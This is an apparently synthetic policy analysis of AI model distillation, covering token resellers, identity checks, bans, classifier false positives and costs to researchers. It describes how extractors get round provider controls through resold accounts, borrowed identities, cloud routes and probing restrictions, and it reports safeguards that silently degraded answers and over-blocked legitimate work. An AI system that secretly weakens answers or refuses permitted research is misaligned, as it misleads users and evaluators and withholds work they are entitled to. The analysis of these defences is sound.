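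Most of the resellers' customers don't appear to be extractors. Qian lists professors, students, technology workers, companies and hobbyists. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, traced 17 unofficial resellers through code published with research and found them in 187 academic papers, most by authors in places such as China where the official services are restricted. A US House committee found that top listings for Claude on the shopping site Taobao had 50,000 transactions and 7,000 repeat purchases, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign' to Distill AI*. These customers keep resellers in business between extraction campaigns, and their requests help hide those of the extractors.

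Some resellers serve extractors. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) lists companies that train models among the buyers, though the evidence is mostly anonymous forum posts. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) surveyed 100 resellers, 40 of which accepted cryptocurrency. Payments from wallets with suspected Chinese links rose above normal in the days after an American company released a new model. Extractors may have caused the rise, since they switch to new models quickly, as MiniMax did, but so do enthusiasts, and Chainalysis says its data can't confirm the cause.

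In May 2026 Qian found that resellers usually charged about a tenth of the list price for Claude, and sometimes a twentieth. In June Lenhard compared 49 resellers and found that the ten cheapest had median prices 94 to 98 percent below list. In October the Korean column *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매* (안, 2026) still put the price at about 10 percent of list.

Resold access was still very cheap six months after the document check began. These figures come from different samples, so they can't establish whether the check raised prices. Anthropic also asked only some users to verify, so sellers may have relied mainly on accounts that never faced the check.

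Anthropic tightened its rules again on 12 November, making access depend on both a user's location and a company's ownership. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026), some users said they lost their accounts after verifying with a Chinese passport, while others could still use Claude. If Anthropic closes the accounts of people who show their own passports, demand for other people's passports may rise.

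Bans haven't pushed resale prices up to list price, because resellers budget for them. CNAS found that one large reseller lists a "ban cost" alongside its other operating expenses. Suppose a reseller with 1,000 accounts loses 100 a week, and each costs 30 dollars to replace. It can expect to spend about 3,000 dollars a week on replacements and add that to its prices. If it sells 60,000 dollars' worth of access a week, bans cost it 5 percent of revenue. An honest customer with one account can't spread the risk this way, and a mistaken ban may stop their work altogether.

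### What a price below list means

A reseller can charge a tenth of the list price only if it pays less than that for its tokens or earns money in some other way. Qian describes several sources of the discount, which have different implications for providers.

Many resellers divide a flat-rate subscription among several customers. Let $F$ be the price of the plan, $a$ the cost of an identity to open the account, and $V$ the list price of the tokens it yields before the provider closes it. To break even, the reseller has to charge at least this share of the list price:

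$$r=\frac{F+a}{V}.$$

Suppose a reseller pays 200 dollars for a monthly plan that yields tokens worth 2,300 dollars at list price, and 30 dollars for the identity used to open the account. The reseller breaks even by selling the tokens at 10 percent of list price. If the identity costs 300 dollars, the break-even price rises to 22 percent, which is still a large discount. If the provider closes the account after three days and use is spread evenly over the month, the reseller gets only 230 dollars' worth of tokens, and the discount disappears even with the 30-dollar identity. A provider can also reduce the discount by lowering the plan's usage cap, but this restricts honest subscribers who use their full allowance.

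Resellers also collect the free credit that providers give new customers. If a new account came with 5 dollars of credit and required only a phone code, a reseller who bought the code at the average American price of 26 cents would get tokens for about 5 percent of list price. The provider would be paying for that discount, and could end it by requiring a stronger identity check before granting the credit. Other sources include unused allowances, company and student discounts, and accounts paid for with stolen cards. Qian could not establish how much of the market depends on stolen cards.

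Some resold tokens don't come from the model the seller names. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 model offerings from three resellers and found that 11 failed a test designed to identify a model from its answers. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8 percent through the official service, but the models resellers sold under that name scored about 37 percent. If a reseller charges 10 percent of list price and answers half of its requests with a very cheap substitute, the customer pays about 20 percent of list price for each genuine answer. An extractor also has to find and discard the substitute answers, or it will train its student model on the wrong model's answers.

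Resellers can also keep their customers' questions and the model's answers and sell them as training data. Several Chinese developers told Qian that resellers made their real profit this way and used cheap access to attract customers. Qian found no proof that resellers do this systematically, but Anthropic later reported that SenseTime had bought such conversations from data vendors. If the developers are right, data sales subsidise the low prices that resellers charge. A reseller may also sell an extractor's carefully written prompts to the extractor's competitors.

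Because of these subsidies, identity checks may still add something to the cost of an account despite a 90 percent discount, but they add too little to cancel it. For an extractor, the price $p$ in the cost model may be 1.50 dollars per million tokens instead of 15, so the well-funded lab could buy its 10 billion tokens for 15,000 dollars rather than 150,000.

A resale price above list would be much better evidence that the checks work, because customers would pay it only if they couldn't easily open an account themselves. If tokens cost 15 dollars per million from the provider and 25 from resellers, the extra 10 dollars would cover the cost of getting round the controls and the seller's profit. A provider could monitor resale prices, which Thomas and colleagues recommended as an early warning of failing defences. It would also have to buy samples, because a reseller may be supplying a substitute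 model, and a low price for that is little evidence about the provider's own checks.

### Other routes to the same models

Companies that can't open an account with the developer may be able to reach the same model through a cloud platform. Chang (2026), in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, relays reports that Ant Group and ByteDance used overseas entities and cloud services to access Claude despite Anthropic's ban. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* names Microsoft's Azure as one of the services. Anthropic responded by expanding its detection and closing accounts.

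CNAS notes that Amazon promises customers not to share their inputs or the model's outputs with the model's developer. Banks and hospitals have good reasons to want that promise, but it prevents Anthropic from looking for extraction in conversations with its models on Amazon. If an extractor spreads its requests over OpenAI's own service, Azure and Amazon, each company sees only part of the pattern.

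Routing services such as OpenRouter also let software developers reach many companies' models through one account and send each request to whichever model is cheapest or best. The model's host may see only the router's credentials and internet address. CNAS points out that routers earn money by handling as many requests as possible. OpenRouter lets customers restrict their requests to models whose developers permit distillation, but only customers who want to obey the rules will use that option.

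Extractors can also collect answers through products built on a model. Lenhard found resellers using accounts at coding tools and companies' support chatbots. The model's developer may have carefully checked the company behind the product, but that check doesn't cover the product's users.

Because an extractor has many routes to model outputs, friction at one provider can cost it much less than it appears to. Suppose a million tokens are worth 60 dollars to the extractor from the best model and 50 dollars from the second-best, and cost 17 dollars from either. The extractor gains 43 dollars per million tokens from the best model and 33 dollars from the second-best. If the best model's provider adds 40 dollars of friction per million tokens, the extractor switches to the second-best model and loses only 10 dollars per million.

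An extractor who switches to another route to the same model loses even less, because the answers are just as good. A developer therefore gains little from strict checks on its own service if a cloud platform sells the same model with weaker ones. Restrictions built into the model's interface, such as Anthropic's check on edited conversations, avoid this problem because they also apply on cloud platforms.

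### Who pays for the defence

Anthropic acknowledged that a provider has a financial incentive to tolerate extraction, and extractors' ability to switch providers strengthens that incentive. Suppose an extractor will spend 30 million dollars at either of two developers with equally good models. It will use the outputs to train a student model that takes 100 million dollars in sales from each developer. If only one developer blocks the extractor, it gives up the chance of earning the 30 million and still loses the 100 million in sales. If both block it, neither loses those sales. A developer therefore gains from blocking only if it expects the other to block too.

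CNAS is more optimistic about developers because it thinks the harm to them from helping a competitor outweighs the extra revenue. It thinks cloud companies have much weaker incentives. They can earn money from whichever model is ahead, and they already sell models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot.

Providers also have less incentive to tolerate extraction when the extractor buys from a reseller. In the shared subscription example, the provider receives $200 for tokens with a list price of $2,300. If the reseller used a stolen card, the provider may have to return the $200, which gives it a reason unrelated to distillation to close the account.

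### Sharing information between companies

Companies could reduce displacement by telling one another which accounts and networks they have caught. CNAS proposes building on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members have begun to share such information. As of June 2026 xAI was not a member, and CNAS wants the forum to admit it and to let routers take part. Members would exchange digital fingerprints of suspicious prompts, so two companies could tell whether they had received the same prompt without showing each other the text.

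Ordinary fingerprints of this kind match only identical text, so an extractor can avoid a match by changing a few words in each request. Account details, internet addresses and patterns of behaviour would probably be more useful. But if companies share them, one company's mistake could lock an honest customer out of every major model.

US companies are unsure how much they may share. Antitrust law limits cooperation between competitors, though in 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns. Congress wrote a similar exemption into a 2015 cybersecurity law. Distillation doesn't fit these rules neatly because it misuses a commercial service rather than relying on malware or a break-in. The exemption was also temporary. As of July 2026, Congress had extended it only to 30 September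 2026 (Sokhansanj, 2026, *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*).

The Stored Communications Act is a separate problem because it restricts what a provider may disclose about customers' messages and records, with an exception for protecting the provider's own rights or property. It is unsettled whether that exception covers routine sharing across an industry. CNAS wants the two agencies to state that companies may share signals that don't reveal message content. It acknowledges that such guidance could clarify the law's exceptions but not extend them.

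### Government action against resellers

In a White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 (NSTM-4), Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He also called legitimate distillation a vital part of creating open models. He promised to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Three US security agencies provided some of that information in their September advisory.

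In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) criticises the government for promising only to explore measures. Uren thinks resale is profitable enough to survive anything short of a ban. The government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models for a time in 2026. Uren thinks these probably would have stopped Chinese distillation, but only because they kept almost everyone else from using the models.

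Congress has considered a more specific measure, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), which would have the State Department regularly identify and publicly name foreign companies that extract from American models. The government could then freeze their assets under US jurisdiction, and would have to decide whether to add them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on 22 April 2026, but it had not become law by July. If it isn't enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

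CNAS supports the bill and also wants the Commerce Department to put resellers on the Entity List. Listing them might not stop them from buying tokens, because as of June the department did not treat access to a model over the internet as subject to its export rules. CNAS therefore also recommends the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let the department control such access. In the meantime, CNAS says, the president could declare a national emergency and forbid American companies to serve named resellers, then impose full sanctions on Chinese AI developers if extraction continues.

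Sanctions work best against a company that can't easily change its name. Zhang and colleagues found that 15 of the 17 resellers they studied were run by individuals who did not disclose their identity, and four had closed by the time they wrote. If the government sanctions such a reseller, the owner can reopen under another name. Large AI developers have more to lose, but punishing them affects relations with China. Uren cites a Reuters report that in June, to avoid a dispute with Beijing, the administration dropped a plan to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List.

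By November the government was taking a harder line. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reported a new Commerce Department rule and a clampdown by the government and American AI companies on tactics Chinese developers had long relied on. This weakens Uren's prediction that Washington would hold back, though it is too early to tell whether resale prices will rise.

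### Why a false identity matters in court

A provider can also sue, but training on a model's answers is hard to treat as theft. Sokhansanj argues that copyright doesn't help, because an AI system can't be an author and distillation doesn't copy the provider's code. Trade secret law protects information that a company tries to keep secret, but anyone with an account can get ordinary answers. Sokhansanj said the case would be different if extractors obtained a model's full private reasoning, but saw no evidence of that in July. Anthropic has since described campaigns to extract this reasoning, so its trade secret claim may now be stronger.

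Breaking a provider's terms of service is a weak basis for a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, the test has been whether someone entered a part of a system that was closed to them, regardless of their purpose. A customer who distils answers from an account they opened honestly has probably broken only a contract. Someone who returns under a false name after the provider has cut them off has a much weaker defence. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had used others' personal details to get past the login on a public website.

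Identity checks can be useful even when extractors get past them cheaply. A forged document or borrowed passport may cost only 30 dollars, but using one gives the provider evidence of deception that an email address alone would not. CNAS adds that using fraudulent credentials may be wire fraud.

Such claims are hardest to enforce against resellers. In December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to its Azure models. The defendants it named were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and Britain.

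## Costs to ordinary and research users, and ways to reduce them

Every control puts some burden on honest users, and that burden is harder to measure than extraction. Although a provider can count the accounts it closes, it can't easily count the developers who left when asked for a passport or the studies that researchers never started. The evidence consists mostly of complaints, a few totals from providers, and what happened to researchers when Twitter replaced free data access with paid plans in 2023.

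### Identity checks that honest people fail

Some of the most concrete complaints about OpenAI's identity check come from people who were willing to take it. In the forum thread *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, a developer describes uploading a government document and taking a live selfie. The software indicated success, but the settings page then showed "Identity rejected" and did not allow a second attempt, so the developer could not use GPT-5.

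Companies have had similar trouble. *Organization Verification Blocked after Identity Mismatch* comes from a firm where one employee started the check but the authorised representative scanned their own document. The faces didn't match, and nobody at the firm could restart the process. In *Organization Verification failed after identity verification*, a company that had used OpenAI's image model for months suddenly had to verify again, and the new check failed.

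We can't tell from these posts how often the check fails, because people who pass in two minutes seldom write about it, but the posts do show how a failure can harm a user. OpenAI's limit of one verification per person hinders an extractor who is testing forged documents, but it can also turn one bad photograph into a lasting refusal. An extractor with a hundred borrowed passports can get around the limit by trying the next one, which an honest developer can't do.

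Users may also struggle to find out whether an identity check accepts documents from their country. A developer asked in *Organization Verification Policy* whether a Russian passport would rule out its holder everywhere or only in Russia. A reply pointed out that Persona, which runs the check for OpenAI, gives very little information about which countries' documents it supports. A Russian doctoral student in Berlin would need to know whether their passport is accepted before planning a thesis around a restricted model.

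Other developers object to the identity check itself. *OpenAI - We need to talk about org verification* quotes Persona's privacy policy, which allows the company to keep face-scan data for up to three years after a person's last interaction with it. The poster infers that Persona keeps identity documents indefinitely, and cites technical documentation showing that Persona's customers can retrieve them. An earlier thread, *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, warns that the data could pass to others if such a contractor goes bankrupt or suffers a break-in.

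One commenter argues that the check may break European data protection law, because explicit consent to the use of biometric data must be freely given, and consent is not really free if customers lose access by refusing. The commenter isn't a lawyer, and the argument is weaker where OpenAI accepts company records instead of a face scan. The question is still serious for individuals, who have no company records to offer.

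Some people say in the same thread that they gave up. One had opened an account to use GPT-5 and decided not to pay OpenAI at all. A German business had prepaid for a year of a chatbot service built on OpenAI's models, then found it was restricted to the older GPT-4 family. The provider's cost $U$ is supposed to include these losses. A handful of posts can't show whether 3 percent of applicants leave, as in the earlier example, or 30 percent.

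The poster also calls the check useless against extractors, who can pay other people to pass it, steal accounts or collect conversations that users have shared publicly. The resale market is evidence for much of this, but "useless" is an overstatement. If the provider closes accounts within hours, a 30-dollar identity can cost more than the tokens an extractor buys with it. The complaint is fairer when closure is slow, because honest applicants then give up their privacy for a check that adds little to an extractor's costs.

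### Accusations and bans

Mistaken bans are rarer than failed checks, but they can stop a whole company's work. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts belonging to one firm in April 2026, and the firm could appeal only through a web form. Anthropic later restored the accounts, and the only apparent explanation was a false positive from an automated system. The article does not connect the suspension to distillation, but a detector for extraction could make the same mistake.

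The closest case is the anonymous Hacker News post of November 2026 about a firm that had 24 hours to prove it was not distilling and suspected its own benchmarks had triggered the accusation. According to KIberblick, the poster never published Anthropic's message and did not return to the discussion. Another Hacker News user reported that a safeguard had flagged a software agent for "reasoning extraction" while the agent was working on tax forms. Neither account has been confirmed.

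Several commenters suggested that someone had stolen the firm's API key, which would explain how a firm that trains no models could produce an extractor's traffic. Anthropic says thieves most often get keys from legitimate customers who accidentally expose them, for instance in public code, and the stolen use then appears under the customer's name. Anthropic's commercial terms make the customer responsible for everything done through the account. If the commenters are right, the detector correctly identified extraction, but the provider accused the customer whose key had been stolen.

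A firm in that position has to prove that it did not do something, which is hard to do in a day. KIberblick recommends using separate keys for production, testing and benchmarks, and logging what each automated process sent and why. The firm could then show that the suspicious requests came from its test program or from none of its programs. Large companies keep such records anyway, but a two-person start-up may not.

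Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, almost eight times the 1.45 million it had reported for the previous six months. It received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans. These figures cover every kind of violation, so they are weak evidence about extraction in particular.

About one appeal in nine or ten succeeded, and successful appeals came to 0.4 percent of all bans. The share of bans that were wrong probably lies between these two rates. Many of the closed accounts were probably disposable ones whose owners never meant to appeal, so 10 percent is too high an estimate for all bans, while 0.4 percent leaves out some honest users who gave up without appealing or who appealed and lost. Even at 0.4 percent, 42,000 people or firms lost access until Anthropic reversed their bans.

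### How a good test flags mostly honest accounts

A good detector can flag more honest accounts than extractors and block more honest requests than extraction attempts. For example, a provider might have 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to extractors. A test that catches 90 percent of extractors and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of honest accounts would flag 90 extractors and about 1,000 honest customers.

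If $\pi$ is the share of accounts that belong to extractors, $s$ the share of those that the test catches and $f$ the share of honest accounts that it wrongly flags, the probability that a flagged account belongs to an extractor is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)f}.$$

In the example, about 8 percent of those flagged are extractors. To raise that share to 50 percent without missing more extractors, the provider would have to cut its false positive rate from 0.1 to 0.009 percent.

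The result changes a great deal if extractors split their use across many accounts. Suppose they hold 20,000 of the million accounts, about as many as the largest proxy network Anthropic described. The same test now flags 18,000 extractor accounts and 980 honest ones, so 95 percent of its flags are right, but almost as many honest customers are flagged as before. A provider that banned every flagged account could truthfully report that nearly all its bans hit extractors, even though it had also shut out almost a thousand honest customers.

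The false positive rate in this example applies to accounts, whereas Anthropic's published rate of under 0.1 percent belongs to a classifier that judges requests. A customer who sends more requests has more chances of a mistake. If each honest request has an independent probability $f$ of triggering the classifier, the probability that an account with $n$ requests triggers it at least once is

$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

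With $f$ at 0.1 percent, the chance of at least one blocked request is about 10 percent for 100 requests, 63 percent for 1,000 and 99 percent for 5,000. A provider that banned accounts after one blocked request would ban nearly all its heavy customers. A higher fixed threshold would still catch the heaviest users. If the provider acts after more than ten blocked requests in a month, an account that sends 1,000 requests is very unlikely to reach that threshold, but one that sends 20,000 can expect about 20 blocks and will almost certainly exceed it. The provider would do better to base its threshold on the share of requests blocked.

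Mistakes also tend to cluster. A classifier that wrongly flags one prompt will probably flag close variations of it, so most customers may never be blocked while a few are blocked hundreds of times. Evaluators are especially likely to be affected because they deliberately send thousands of variations.

Research users also resemble extractors in other ways. Many researchers have one model grade another's output against a rubric, as DeepSeek did with Claude. Anthropic also noticed that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their requests. Thirty students who start the same assignment at the same time, using accounts paid for with their department's credit card, would match that description.

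### What limits and fees do to academic evaluation

An academic evaluation can be as large as an extraction campaign. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford, 2022) tested 30 language models with about 17.4 million queries containing 12.2 billion tokens. The well-funded lab in the earlier cost model wanted fewer tokens (10 billion), and Anthropic's first disclosure involved slightly fewer exchanges (16 million). Testing the commercial models cost about 38,000 dollars, and testing the open ones took about 19,500 hours of processor time.

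Spread evenly across the models, that is about 580,000 queries and 400 million tokens each. At 15 dollars per million tokens, testing one model would cost 6,000 dollars, or less if most of the tokens were input. Under a spending cap of 500 dollars a month, the test would take a year, by which time the provider might have replaced the model. A classifier with a false positive rate of 0.1 percent would block about 580 of the queries, and the researchers would have to work out whether the missing answers had distorted the scores.

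The risk of a ban can discourage research even when the money is available. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examines this for red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses. It finds that the terms and enforcement methods AI companies use against abusers also deter good-faith researchers, who fear suspension or a lawsuit. The evidence is mainly a comparison of company policies with researchers' experiences, which makes a good case that the deterrent exists but can't show how many studies have been lost.

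The artist Reid Southen tested whether the image generator Midjourney would reproduce frames from well-known films. *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (Marcus and Southen, 2024) reports that Midjourney banned Southen after the first results appeared and did not refund the subscription. Southen opened new accounts to finish the work, and Midjourney banned those too. From the provider's side, this was account splitting by a user it had already removed. A rule that treats every return after a ban as proof of bad faith would also catch this project.

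### When Twitter began to charge

Twitter, now called X, is a larger test of what happens when a company starts charging researchers for access that had been free. Its reasons closely resembled those given for controls on AI models. In February 2023 the company's owner, Elon Musk, said that scammers and manipulators were abusing the free API because it required neither verification nor payment. He suggested that charging about 100 dollars a month and checking users' identities would "clean things up greatly".

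Before Twitter introduced new plans in spring 2023, approved academics could collect 10 million posts a month at no charge. Under the new plans, 100 dollars a month bought 10,000 posts and 5,000 dollars bought a million. Wired reported that the cheapest enterprise package cost 42,000 dollars a month for 50 million posts. Small projects therefore paid the most per post, at 1 cent in the smallest plan compared with less than a tenth of a cent in the enterprise package. A team that wanted to keep its old allowance would have needed the enterprise package, at about half a million dollars a year.

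Then in July, Musk limited how many posts people could read each day, blaming extreme levels of scraping. The limits were 6,000 for paying, verified accounts, 600 for other accounts and 300 for new ones. Users complained immediately, and he raised all three limits within hours.

A survey by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which Reuters reported in November 2023, found 30 cancelled research projects, 47 stalled ones and 27 whose researchers had moved to another platform. Most respondents also feared that X would sue them over their findings or their use of data. The survey shows that more than a hundred projects were disrupted, but not what share of all Twitter research stopped, because researchers who had lost access had more reason to answer.

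Murtfeldt, Alterman and colleagues found 27,453 studies that had used Twitter data since 2006 in *RIP Twitter API* (2024). The number published each year rose until 2023, when it fell by 13 percent. They expected a further decline, since many papers published in 2023 would have used data collected before the API change.

Charging probably caused part of the fall, but it is unclear how much because no comparable group of researchers kept free access. Interest in the pandemic, a favourite subject of Twitter studies, was fading, many users had left the platform, and databases take time to list recent papers, so the 13 percent figure could overstate the effect of charging. It could also understate the effect because of the delay between collecting data and publishing. Both studies looked at the effect on research, but neither measured whether the fees reduced the number of bots.

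Unlike Twitter, AI companies have charged for their APIs from the start, so researchers have built their budgets around a price. Model access also costs much less. A year of Twitter's enterprise package cost 504,000 dollars, which would buy 33.6 billion tokens at 15 dollars per million, nearly three times the total in the Stanford evaluation. Researchers who want to know how language models behave in general can often study one with open weights, whereas Twitter's archive had no equivalent elsewhere.

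The comparison works better for questions about a particular closed model, such as whether it gives worse medical advice in Swahili than in English, because researchers can't answer them by studying another model. It also holds for surcharges and fees that ignore a project's purpose. A price that barely affects a company can stop an unfunded study, even if its results would have been useful to the public.

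### Research credits and education tiers

Providers can offset fees with free credit. As of 2025, OpenAI's programme for researchers offered up to 1,000 dollars in credit, valid for twelve months, and the company reviewed applications quarterly. At 15 dollars per million tokens, the full amount buys about 67 million tokens. That would cover a modest study but only about a sixth of the cost of testing one model on the scale of the Stanford evaluation.

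One such grant would cover the needs of the hobbyist in the cost model several times over, and about two thirds of the start-up's. A large lab would need 150 grants to collect 10 billion tokens, so it would have to submit 150 plausible research proposals from different people. The review protects the grant money quite well, but it can delay a student by up to three months.

The greater weakness is that the company chooses who may study its models, so it can favour friendly researchers without openly rejecting a critic. Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies delegate the choice to universities or other independent bodies. Credits also don't raise an evaluator's rate limits or stop a classifier from flagging a benchmark.

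Education and start-up tiers are broader, and extractors have already abused Anthropic's. A university email address is a weak credential because universities issue thousands of them and many keep working after graduation. If each address comes with its own discount and limit, an extractor can get hundreds of accounts through one careless university.

A provider could instead give the university one large allowance and let it divide the tokens among its members. Fake students would then use up tokens meant for real ones, so the university would have a reason to look for them. This spares students individual passport checks and caps how much output an extractor can collect. It does little for independent researchers, or for students at small colleges that never sign an agreement.

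### Slower steps before a ban

A provider that only suspects extraction can slow the account, ask for an explanation or an identity document, and ban the holder only if the answer is unconvincing. In the base-rate example, an immediate ban would remove 90 extractors and 1,000 honest customers. Suppose a review clears 95 percent of the honest customers and mistakenly clears 20 percent of the extractors. Then 72 extractors and 50 honest customers would lose access.

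So the review saves 950 honest customers but lets 18 more extractors stay, and it gives all 90 extractors time to collect answers while they wait. If the provider cuts an account in Anthropic's Start tier to 1 percent of its full speed during the review, the account can produce only 1.4 million tokens a day. A small business could still answer a few customers, but a busy coding assistant would effectively stop.

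Slowing accounts under review also lets the provider give users a longer deadline to respond. A firm that has to find old logs and explain its benchmarks would find seven days far more useful than 24 hours. A week at 1 percent speed would yield about 10 million tokens, worth 150 dollars, so an extractor would gain little unless it had thousands of accounts under review at once.

### Notice and appeal

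Customers can challenge a restriction only if they know about it. Anthropic learned how much users care about this in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that silently weakened some answers. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, the system card (the document describing the model) said the safeguards targeted work on frontier language models, such as building systems for their initial training. The post objects that no clear line separates this work from much of AI safety research, and that Anthropic's earlier classifiers had often blocked too much.

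Silent weakening is particularly harmful to evaluators because a deliberately poor answer looks like a limitation of the model, while a refusal is visible in the results. Suppose Fable could solve 80 percent of a set of problems and a safeguard spoiled a quarter of its correct answers. The evaluator would publish a score of 60 percent and have no way of knowing it was wrong.

Anthropic reversed the policy within days. It apologised in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) and said that users would now see when flagged requests went to the older Opus 4.8, and that API customers would be given a reason. It had preferred invisible safeguards, it said, because people can probe visible ones, so those must be more robust and take longer to build. Invisible safeguards could also be narrower and produce fewer false positives. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic kept restricting some requests, partly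 because its terms forbid customers to build competing AI systems, and said the restrictions did not affect the vast majority of coding and machine learning work.

Telling users when a restriction applies can help extractors find ways around it. The lab that sent Claude 12,000 test requests could find a working method only because it could tell which ones had failed. But hiding changes to the answers delays such a lab more than it stops it, because extractors already test answers for quality and discard the bad ones. Ordinary customers don't run these checks, so hidden changes are more likely to mislead them. A workable compromise is to tell users that a restriction applies and give its general category, without revealing which words triggered it.

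Appeals give providers a second chance to correct mistakes, but extractors can use them too. The main cost to the provider is labour. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in six months, or about 2,200 a day. If each took ten minutes, the company would need about 46 full-time reviewers. A company of Anthropic's size can afford that, but ten minutes is hardly enough to examine a firm's test code. Providers could reserve longer reviews for accounts with a payment history, which an extractor can't create quickly, but new customers would then be less well protected against mistakes.

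### Legal protection for good-faith research

Longpre and colleagues propose that AI companies make two commitments to researchers who follow accepted rules for testing and for disclosing what they find. The legal commitment is not to sue these researchers, and the technical one is to protect their accounts from suspension. Researchers need both because someone who is safe from a lawsuit can still lose their account in the middle of a study.

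American law only partly protects researchers who test AI models. In 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research, but a company can still sue for breach of contract. In 2024 the US Copyright Office considered exempting people who test AI models from the ban on circumventing technical locks. It recommended against the exemption, largely because the obstacles researchers described came from the platforms' control over accounts and not from the ban. An exemption would therefore have done little for a researcher whose provider had closed their account.

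An extractor could exploit a safe harbour by calling its dataset a research project. The protection can depend on steps that are hard for an extractor to imitate, such as registering the study in advance, naming the people responsible and reporting what happened to the collected answers. A blanket ban on training student models would exclude the research that tests these defences. Limiting the student model's size and forbidding its commercial use would be less restrictive, but the provider would still have to trust the researcher not to pass on the answers.

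Sokhansanj argues that policymakers should ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they lock in new restrictions on models. It makes sense for companies to do the same.

### Refunds for blocked requests

许 reports that Anthropic acknowledges its charge for blocked requests affects some legitimate users. A provider could refund anyone who shows that a block was mistaken, but few users would file a claim over a two-cent request, and an extractor could automate thousands of claims.

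An automatic allowance would be simpler. The provider could charge nothing for blocked requests until they exceed 0.1 percent of an account's total requests, so a typical honest customer would pay almost nothing for the classifier's mistakes. An account that sent 12,000 test requests would get 12 of them free. Splitting those requests across accounts wouldn't help, because the allowance is proportional to use. An extractor could increase its allowance by adding ordinary requests, but it would have to pay for a thousand of them to get one more free attempt.

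The allowance would not be enough for someone who studies model reasoning and has 2 percent of their requests blocked. They would need an individual exemption, which again raises the question of who decides what counts as research.

### Separating a platform's customers

Restricting or banning a whole account is most unfair when the account serves many people. If one user of a coding platform extracts answers, closing the platform's account punishes thousands of others. On 20 October 2026 Anthropic introduced user profiles, which let it restrict or ban a single customer of a platform or reseller instead of the whole organisation. The platform or reseller registers each customer and attaches the profile's identifier to every request made for that customer.

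A day later it added fields that show the platform which of its customers are restricted. Some organisations can also receive an automatic message when a restriction starts or ends. The platform can then ask its customer what happened. Without profiles, the platform might first learn of the problem when its own service stopped.

Anthropic's *List User Profiles* explains that the platform supplies details such as the customer's country, and that Anthropic does not verify them. A dishonest reseller could therefore split one extractor's requests among fifty invented customers, which would be account splitting inside a single account. It could also replace each profile that Anthropic bans, because new profiles are free, so Anthropic still needs the power to act against a platform whose customers repeatedly turn out to be extractors.

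A platform can create a link that sends a customer to a verification portal, according to Anthropic's *User Profiles*. Platforms could sensibly let small customers through unchecked and verify those who use a lot or attract suspicion. Profiles also record whether a customer is using a product built on Claude or is a company buying resold access, and the companies deserve closer attention.

Profiles help honest platforms most, because these platforms can use them to show that the suspicious requests came from one customer. They would not have helped the firm in the November case if its own benchmarks were the trigger, because there was no outside customer to single out. They also do not help people who buy from an unauthorised reseller, because the reseller has reason to hide its customers.

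### Who bears which cost

With the controls as they stood in late 2026, the costs fell on the four kinds of user roughly as follows.

| User | Limits on quantity | Identity checks | Charges and surcharges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user | Seldom reaches a limit | Some leave to protect their privacy; a rejected document can shut out others for good | Hardly notices a charge per token, but a fixed account fee would weigh heavily |
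| Heavy commercial customer | Low starting limits can delay a launch; higher tiers are ample | Can usually supply company records, but one failed check may block the whole firm | Would pay most under prices that rise with volume; pays little for wrongly blocked requests |
| Academic researcher or evaluator | Spending caps can stretch a large evaluation over months, and repetitive traffic invites suspicion | Nationality or missing company records may exclude some | Fees can end a project with no budget; credits cover only modest studies |
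| Extractor | A small one fits within the limits; a large one uses more accounts | A hobbyist may give up; a large lab buys identities or goes through a reseller | Avoids rising prices by splitting accounts; pays for blocked requests until it finds a method that works |
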